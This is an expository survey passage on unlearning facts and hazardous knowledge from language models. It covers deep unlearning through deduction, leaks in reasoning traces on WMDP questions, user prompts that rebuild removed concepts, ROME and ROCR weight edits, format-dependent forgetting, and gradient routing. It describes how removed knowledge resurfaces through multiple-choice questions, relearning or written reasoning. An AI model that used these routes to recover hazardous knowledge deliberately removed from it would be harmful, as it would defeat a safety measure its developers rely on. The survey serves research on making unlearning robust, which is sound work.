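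Wu and colleagues define "deep unlearning" to exclude this. Let K be the set of facts that the model knew at first, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a list of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". The deductive closure, written Ω, contains everything that follows from a set of facts by repeated use of the rules. A method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

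k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

In words, nobody can deduce k from the facts that remain.

To see how many facts this can involve, give Camila and Xavier an invented daughter, Nora. Suppose the model knows six things besides the target:

1. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
2. Camila's husband is Xavier.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Camila's child is Nora.
5. Wyatt's sister is Nora.
6. Nora's father is Xavier.

Fact 1 reveals the target by itself, so the developer must remove it. Facts 2 and 3 together imply the target, as do facts 4 and 5, so the developer must also remove at least one fact from each pair. Removing facts 3 and 4 is not enough, because facts 2 and 6 show that Nora is Camila's child. This restores fact 4, which together with fact 5 reveals the target. Removing facts 2 and 5 also fails, because facts 3 and 6 show that Wyatt and Nora have the same father and are therefore siblings.

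Removing facts 3 and 5 works because the model then has nothing that connects Wyatt to the family. Removing facts 2 and 4 also works, because it cuts Camila off instead. Either way, the developer has to delete three true facts in addition to the target. A real set of facts would also include reversed statements, such as "Xavier's child is Wyatt", which the developer would have to delete too.

Wu and colleagues call such a list minimal if putting any one fact back would make the target deducible again. They built a dataset of 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, in which deeply unlearning a single fact can mean removing more than ten others. They then fine-tuned four models on the dataset and measured two things after unlearning:

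recall = share of the facts on a minimal list that the model lost

accuracy = share of all other facts that it kept

If a target has several minimal lists, recall uses the one that the method came closest to completing.

The researchers tried to unlearn 55 facts one at a time, with four methods. No method averaged at least 80% on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 80%, the best accuracy was 77%, so removing one family relationship also removed almost a quarter of the unrelated facts. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, while biographical details such as jobs survived better. Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little damage.

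Even a recall of 80% may leave the target deducible. In the family above, a method that removed the target and facts 1 and 3, but left fact 5, would have a recall of 75% and still leave the target deducible. Recall measures how much of the necessary removal a method has completed, but deduction can succeed until the last fact on the list is gone, unless the method also happens to have removed something else that the remaining deduction needs.

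Fixed rules also simplify how people draw conclusions. Xavier's son might be Camila's stepson, for instance. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore allow for evidence of varying strength. In one of their examples, a model has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They use Wikidata to suggest facts that might connect the two ends of the forgotten one, and ask the unlearned model whether each is true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. A fact counts if the model answers "yes" and its uncertainty is low enough:

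H = −Σ p · log₂ p ≤ 1

Here p is the probability of each option. If "yes" is at 90% and "unknown" at 10%, H is 0.47 and the fact counts. If both are at 50%, H is 1, which is the limit. A stronger language model then rates how well the collected facts support the forgotten one.

Wei and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate forgetting, and that related facts can undermine it even when the model is unsure of them. In this test, the judge does the reasoning, so the result concerns what a capable outsider could work out with the unlearned model's help. The judge probably already knows that Mount Fuji is a volcano, which could make weak evidence look convincing. Wei and colleagues found that its verdicts closely agreed with those of human experts, but the experts may also have known the answer beforehand.

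A developer who has to remove supporting facts would want to remove as few as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it. In the paper's example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books are siblings follows from their having the same parents. If the model is 90% confident about each of Ron's parents, 70% confident that Arthur is Ginny's father and 60% confident that Molly is her mother, the minimum cut removes both facts about Ginny, with a total weight of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3.

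The researchers tested this in two models released in 2026, using 100 facts from the books for each. The table shows results for NPO with a retain set. "Routes weakened" measures how much confidence the model lost in the supporting facts. Each chain of facts is scored by its weakest fact, and 1 is the best score. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of related questions to which the model gave the same answer as before.

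| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: routes weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, the cut had most of the effect of removing every supporting fact and did much less damage, but on Gemma it left many routes fairly strong. The method depends on finding the routes, and on Gemma the search found 1,376 valid ones, compared with 2,794 in the researchers' own map of the books. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

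The figures for related questions understate how much else the model forgets, because those questions exclude the supporting facts. If the model forgets who Ginny's parents are, the figures do not drop, even though nobody asked it to forget that.

It is less certain whether a language model can make such deductions unaided. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model learned about an unnamed city only from hints scattered across its training documents. Without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, it could state that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions. By contrast, the models in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) had little success in deriving new knowledge from facts they had learned in training, even when those facts appeared next to each other in the training text. Both results could be right if a model can more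 easily draw a conclusion from many hints that agree on it than from two facts that it has to join.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

Written reasoning removes much of this difficulty. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a "trace", before its final answer. If the trace says "Louis Joseph was French", the model no longer has to carry France through its layers as an unstated middle step. The word is now in the input, so the model can find France's continent with a single lookup. This is also why thinking helped GPT-5 and Gemini-3 recall facts that they could not produce directly. Visible answer words had a similar effect in text diffusion models. In Stable Diffusion, however, nothing in the unfinished image changes the encoded prompt.

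*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) adds reasoning traces to the TOFU questions about invented authors. DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned about similar questions on real authors, and GPT-4o then wrote traces in the same style for the invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller reasoning model on this data, tried to make it forget 1% of the questions, and scored its answers and traces separately. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 means complete forgetting.

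| Training on the forget set | Answers | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the answer with "I don't know" | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Replace trace and answer with "I don't know" | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Replace the trace with plausible but inconclusive reasoning | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent on the answer | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the trace | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The top row is the clearest warning against testing only final answers. By that test, unlearning was almost completely successful, but the model's traces still contained nearly all of the original reasoning. This is partly a result of the training design, since this version did not train on the traces. But a developer who applied an ordinary unlearning method to a reasoning model and checked only the answers would get the same result.

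Gradient ascent on the trace removed more of the answers than gradient ascent on the answers, which suggests that the model relied on its written reasoning to reach them. The pattern reversed when Yoon and colleagues removed 10% of the questions, where gradient ascent on the answers scored 0.58 for answers and gradient ascent on the traces scored 0.33. Before the model learned any of the invented facts, its answers already shared about 40% of the correct wording, so even perfect unlearning is unlikely to score 1.

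Suppressing the reasoning trace is not a reliable solution. When Yoon and colleagues made the unlearned models skip their reasoning or keep it very short, some forgotten answers came back. One model appeared to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally but still gave many correct answers without a reasoning trace. It had been trained to write "I don't know" in its reasoning, so the forgetting may have depended on the trace, which would make it another form of prompt-keyed erasure.

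Reasoning traces can also leak hazardous knowledge. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to reasoning models and tested them on the WMDP questions. Accuracy on final answers fell as intended, but 19.7% of the traces from an 8-billion-parameter model still contained relevant information. The researchers used another model to classify the traces. The 19.7% includes traces that only supplied related knowledge or ruled out a wrong option, so it is an upper estimate of how often a trace revealed the answer itself.

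Unlearning also damaged the ability to reason. After NPO, a 14-billion-parameter model scored zero on three difficult tests of mathematics and science, and RMU also reduced its scores. Wang, Fan and colleagues found that skipping the trace, or discouraging words such as "wait" that prolong it, did not reliably stop the leaks. Their method disrupts the model's internal activations on traces about the unwanted subject while training it on ordinary reasoning examples. This reduced leaks and preserved more of the reasoning ability.

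The words that bring a concept back can also come from the user. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) distinguish basic facts, which they call "axioms", from the "theorems" built out of them. In their example, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big", "striped" and "cat" for other purposes, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and have the model reason about tigers as before. Removing those basic concepts too would damage what the model knows about zebras.

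Retraining from scratch without any mention of tigers would not help either, because the retrained model would know the same basic concepts. Shumailov and colleagues argue, without testing it experimentally, that unlearning cannot keep a model from using forbidden knowledge unless its inputs and outputs are filtered. Their argument applies much more to abilities and general concepts than to particular facts, because a user who has to tell the model a fact, such as that Louis Joseph was French, learns nothing when the model repeats it.

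Image generators also have this weakness. Someone could ask one that has lost the word "tiger" for a large striped cat. The weakness is greater in a language model because the model can work out consequences that the user has not described.

### Whether a derivable fact counts as erased

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether multi-hop knowledge should disappear, because facts are so interconnected that the forgetting could spread to many others. The answer depends on why someone wants the fact removed.

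The usual standard for removing the influence of particular training data is a model retrained without it. That model might still deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child from the rest of its training data. An unlearning method that leaves the same deduction possible therefore meets the standard, and deep unlearning requires more than retraining could achieve.

Privacy is a harder case. A person who wants a family relationship kept secret gains little if anyone can deduce it by asking two questions, even if the model never outputs it directly. But preventing the deduction means deleting true facts about other people, who may not object to those facts staying in the model. For hazardous knowledge, the supporting facts may be ordinary chemistry or biology that many users need. In both cases, restricting the model's outputs may do less harm than deleting all the facts from which the answer can be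 deduced.

A fair test would separate what a method failed to remove from what any model trained on the remaining facts could infer. The comparison Skow and colleagues used for languages would also do this for reasoning, at least with invented facts. By that standard, "Europe" counts as a leak only if the unlearned model gives that answer more often than a model trained on everything about Louis Joseph except his citizenship.

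## Whether a fact can be erased at one place inside a language model

The many ways of asking for a fact would matter less if they all led to a similar representation inside the network. "Where was Mary Shelley born?", "Mary Shelley's birthplace is" and the same question in German all mention her, and a model may represent her in much the same way each time before it retrieves any facts about her. A developer could then erase the fact at that point, with an edit that depends on the representation and not on the wording of the prompt. The language model would have a bottleneck after all, a few layers further in than the one in an image generator. Research on how language models recall facts gives this objection a good deal of support.

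### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, which Basu and colleagues later applied to Stable Diffusion. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name, and measured how much restoring one internal state raised the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject when they process the end of its name, and that attention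 later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues found that by the upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, almost half of the 50 words most strongly represented at the end of a subject's name were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

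In Stable Diffusion, a concept's name passed through one point in the text encoder, although many layers of the U-Net held the visual knowledge. GPT-type models seem to store a fact more locally, in a band of MLP layers acting at one token, but far more kinds of input can reach the stored fact.

The most direct evidence that different names for the same thing lead to the same place inside a model comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. For 99% of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama was the same for most misspellings and variants of his name. They found similar stability when they used the FBI's acronym instead of its full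 name and when they wrote "Paris" in other languages.

Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron's activation, at three times its normal strength, reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same kind of test succeeded for 131 of the 200 entities. Yona and colleagues also replaced names with an "X" and gave the model an average entity representation in their place. On 109 questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was then among its five most probable next tokens 1.8% of the time. Activating the correct neuron raised this to 63.3%, while activating another entity's neuron left it at 1.8%.

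For a popular entity in Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron can act much like the name's position in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. But the effects were weaker in the other models, and even in Qwen a third of the entities failed the suppression test. The researchers also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the 63.3% figure.

### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

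Meng and colleagues used their findings to design an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory in which a key vector k retrieves a value vector v = W·k. The key, k\*, is the layer's average activation at the end of the subject's name, measured after 50 short random texts. The value, v\*, is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then finds a matrix Ŵ that satisfies

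Ŵ·k\* = v\*, while keeping ‖Ŵ·K − V‖² as small as possible

where K and V stand for the keys and values already in the memory. UCE does something similar with the embedding of an artist's name, but ROME takes its key from inside the network, so any wording that produces nearly the same key should retrieve the new value. On one standard test, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in 99.8% of cases.

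This success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds the right place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) using GPT-J, in which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had found a pattern similar to that in GPT-2 XL. For each of 652 facts, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, edited each of those layers with ROME, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had located the fact.

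Edits were not more successful where causal tracing showed a stronger effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, along with three other variants of the task and three other editing methods. In these tests, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

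Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Editing a layer can therefore override a fact even when tracing does not find the fact there. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They caution that they tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a different explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only selected layers and gave the skipped layers the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the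 skipped layers.

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that could produce the answer, deeper and longer than the usual one. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds by interrupting a necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. Their results suggest that an edit to one layer could leave a backup path intact, though they did not try to erase anything. The bottleneck would then be limited to the end of the subject's name but spread across multiple layers.

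### Unlearning at the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they think this is because it selects components with a large effect on the output. These are often components that turn a recalled fact into an answer. If an edit changes only those, the fact remains in the network and another question format may extract it. Guo and colleagues therefore edit the MLP layers that look the fact up.

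One of Guo and colleagues' datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B, and from layer 2 to layer 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in that range, using one loss to make the model forget the targeted facts, one to preserve its answers about the other athletes, and one to preserve its performance on ordinary text.

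The table shows accuracy after they trained models to forget which athletes play basketball. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
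| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The clearest example of superficial forgetting came from attribution patching, where the model never named the right sport in the original format but chose it 77% of the time from a list. Training the lookup layers prevented this, and training all the weights largely did too. Both methods scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the gap between 11.0% and 19.6% is weak evidence that one removed more knowledge than the other. Since every forgotten athlete played basketball, a model could also appear to have forgotten by avoiding the word "basketball".

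Another experiment is more convincing because it rules out that shortcut. Guo and colleagues reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to randomly chosen wrong sports. In multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the other edited models. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing all the weights, or even randomly chosen ones, was also competitive in this test, so resistance to relearning does not depend entirely on finding the right layers.

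These results contradict those of Hase and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because the two studies asked different questions. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts at which layer an edit will change the answer most, while Guo and colleagues asked whether the change survives a new format. An edit at almost any layer may change the answer, while its location still affects how well the change carries over to other formats.

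### Forgetting that follows the question format

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured how much ordinary unlearning depends on format. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people and asks about each with a plain question, a sentence with a gap, a multiple-choice question, and a question the model must answer letter by letter. The table gives the percentage reduction in the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column gives each method's largest reduction across all formats on facts the model should have kept.

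| Method | Plain question | Fill in the gap | Multiple choice | Letter by letter | Largest loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Training to refuse | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| Preferring refusals (DPO) | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 | 33 |
| Concept redirection (ROCR) | 71 | 60 | 25 | 29 | 8 |

The two refusal-based methods train on questions and answers, and they worked best on plain questions. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary text. They worked about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but much less well when the answer used different tokens from those in the training text. For example, a model trained against "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth can still choose option A if that option is 1947, because the training didn't make "A" less likely.

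Later work confirms that forgetting depends on the question format, but finds a different ranking of formats. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that forgetting carried over poorly from the training examples to questions with the same meaning. True-or-false questions showed more forgetting than multiple-choice or fill-in-the-gap questions. A developer therefore can't test one "hard" format and assume that the fact won't surface in the others.

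Ye and colleagues propose to act on what the formats have in common, the person. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes the model treat one concept as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. It works in three steps:

1. It averages an MLP layer's activation at the end of "Stephen King" over five sentences. This gives the key, k_f.
2. It averages the layer's hidden states for both names, h_f for King and h_t for Trump, and shifts the MLP's original output for King, v_f, by the difference: v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f).
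3. It changes the MLP's second matrix so that k_f produces v_r, and restricts the change to directions that barely affect the activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries.

The calculation takes about 21 seconds and needs no list of facts about King. After the edit, the model's output for King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal*. The edit worked best in fairly early layers, but not in the earliest, where the model may not yet have formed a concept from the name.

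On Llama, ROCR caused more forgetting than the other methods in every format and did the least damage to other facts. But the amount of forgetting still depended on the format, with a reduction of 71% for plain questions and 25% for multiple choice. The original model gave the correct multiple-choice option a probability of about 71%, so random guessing among the four options would be a reduction of 65%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the reductions ranged from 59% for plain questions to 19% for multiple choice. NPO produced a larger reduction than ROCR on Mistral's letter-by-letter questions, but it damaged retained facts in that format almost as much.

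The redirection also makes the model state falsehoods about a real person. That may be acceptable in a test, but someone who asks a company to remove their personal details is unlikely to want them replaced with another person's biography.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines causal tracing with tests that transplant weights between models to select the MLP layers for unlearning a person's identity in models that process both images and text. Using both methods makes sense given the finding by Hase and colleagues that a component involved in recall is not necessarily a good place to edit.

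### Routes that an internal edit should close, and those it misses

An edit that responds to the representation of Stephen King should cover reworded questions about him, as well as nicknames, misspellings and translations that produce the same representation. Lizzo and Heck's results fit this expectation, since the only method that passed their test in other languages removed directions from the model's weights. The edit should also apply to the model's own writing. If a reasoning model writes "Stephen King" in its trace, the name passes through the edited layer like any other text. ROCR still needs to be tested for leaks in reasoning traces.

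"Who wrote *Carrie*?" doesn't contain King's name, so the model presumably starts from the representation of the novel, which the edit doesn't change. The example questions that Ye and colleagues print all mention King, so their results provide little evidence about recall that starts from the novel.

Editing experiments have found this problem with reversed questions. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), every editing algorithm has it, including ROME and its successor MEMIT. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) gives examples in which an edit succeeded in the original direction, but the reversed question still produced the old fact. Even with IKE, which supplies the new fact in the prompt instead of changing weights, Llama-3-8B answered only about half of the reversed questions correctly, and most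 of its wrong answers gave the old fact.

A developer can add a second key for the other direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for text diffusion models by building an edit from both ends of the same statement. But for a famous author, the other ends include every book, character and film adaptation that could lead to the name.

**Lookups in later layers.** Suppose a user asks when the author of *Carrie* was born. To answer without writing out its reasoning, a model has to identify Stephen King internally and then find his year of birth. *Before the Word* (2026) describes earlier research by Biran and colleagues, in which models identified the unstated middle entity (here, King) in early layers but took the second step in later ones. If King's representation appears only in layers after the edited one, the edit can't act on it.

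This limitation may matter less than it seems, because models often fail at the second step of silent reasoning even before an edit. Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66% of wrong answers by copying a later internal state back into an earlier layer. When the second step succeeds, the upper layers must be able to supply the fact somehow, and an edit to the lower layers may leave that ability intact.

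Simple questions can draw on later layers too. For 30% of the answers that attention extracted in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Editing early MLP layers does not remove these links, although it may pass the wrong subject to those heads.

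### Building a removable place during training

Instead of searching a finished model for the place where it stores a subject, a developer can decide on the place before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Training normally changes every weight according to its gradient, which shows how a small change in the weight would affect the error. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask. For a unit with activation a, the program uses

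output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where "stop" passes on the value of a but blocks its gradient. The output is always a, so the model's prediction doesn't change. With m = 1 the example trains the unit normally, and with m = 0 no learning passes through it.

Cloud and colleagues routed a 303-million-parameter model's learning of the word "California" to a single entry in its internal vectors. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry, although the researchers had not routed them there. They call this effect absorption. It matters because a developer can never label every text about a subject. If the developer only leaves the labelled texts out of the training data, the model can still learn the subject from the texts that the labelling missed. With routing, those unlabelled texts may also train the designated part of the network.

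One method for removing a subject from a language model adds extra neurons, channels what the model learns from text labelled as being about that subject into those neurons during training, and then deletes them. A short round of training on other data repairs the damage caused by the deletion. When only some of the text about the subject was labelled, this method removed more of the model's knowledge of it than filtering the labelled text out of the training data did.

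Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the method further as selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve one of 32 attention heads and a few dozen MLP units for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as about the subject changes only these weights. For some of the text labelled harmless, they switch these weights off so the model learns to work without them. All remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

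The first test was to remove Spanish from small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 0.965 / 144, or 0.7%. Leakage under data filtering would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but this range is far too small to predict the behaviour of a commercial model.

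In the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter. The model needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

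The researchers then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until their biology performance matched that of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly lower general performance. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general performance, and the two relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages. Both were still far more resistant than the model unlearned with RMU.

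Gradient routing confines what a model learns about a subject to reserved weights, whereas ROCR and ROME intercept access to knowledge. If the reserved weights hold nearly everything the model learned about the subject, deleting them should block every use of that knowledge, including in reversed questions and silent reasoning. However, the experiments measured how well models predicted text and did not test these uses individually. A model could also still deduce facts from its remaining knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues expect that users could restore some abilities by supplying the missing information in a prompt.

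The developer also has to choose the subject before training. This is feasible for a broad field such as biology, but not for a person who asks to be removed a year later. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) makes the choice more flexible by training a separate removable module for each of several fields, so that one model can serve users with different permissions. The paper also finds that training the shared part of the network on text from a restricted field makes the model more competent in that field, but makes the field harder to separate from the rest of the model.

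*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the technique to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. It routes later training into small adapters attached to a frozen, already trained model. Deleting an adapter can remove what the model learned during that training, but it cannot remove facts that the frozen weights already contained.
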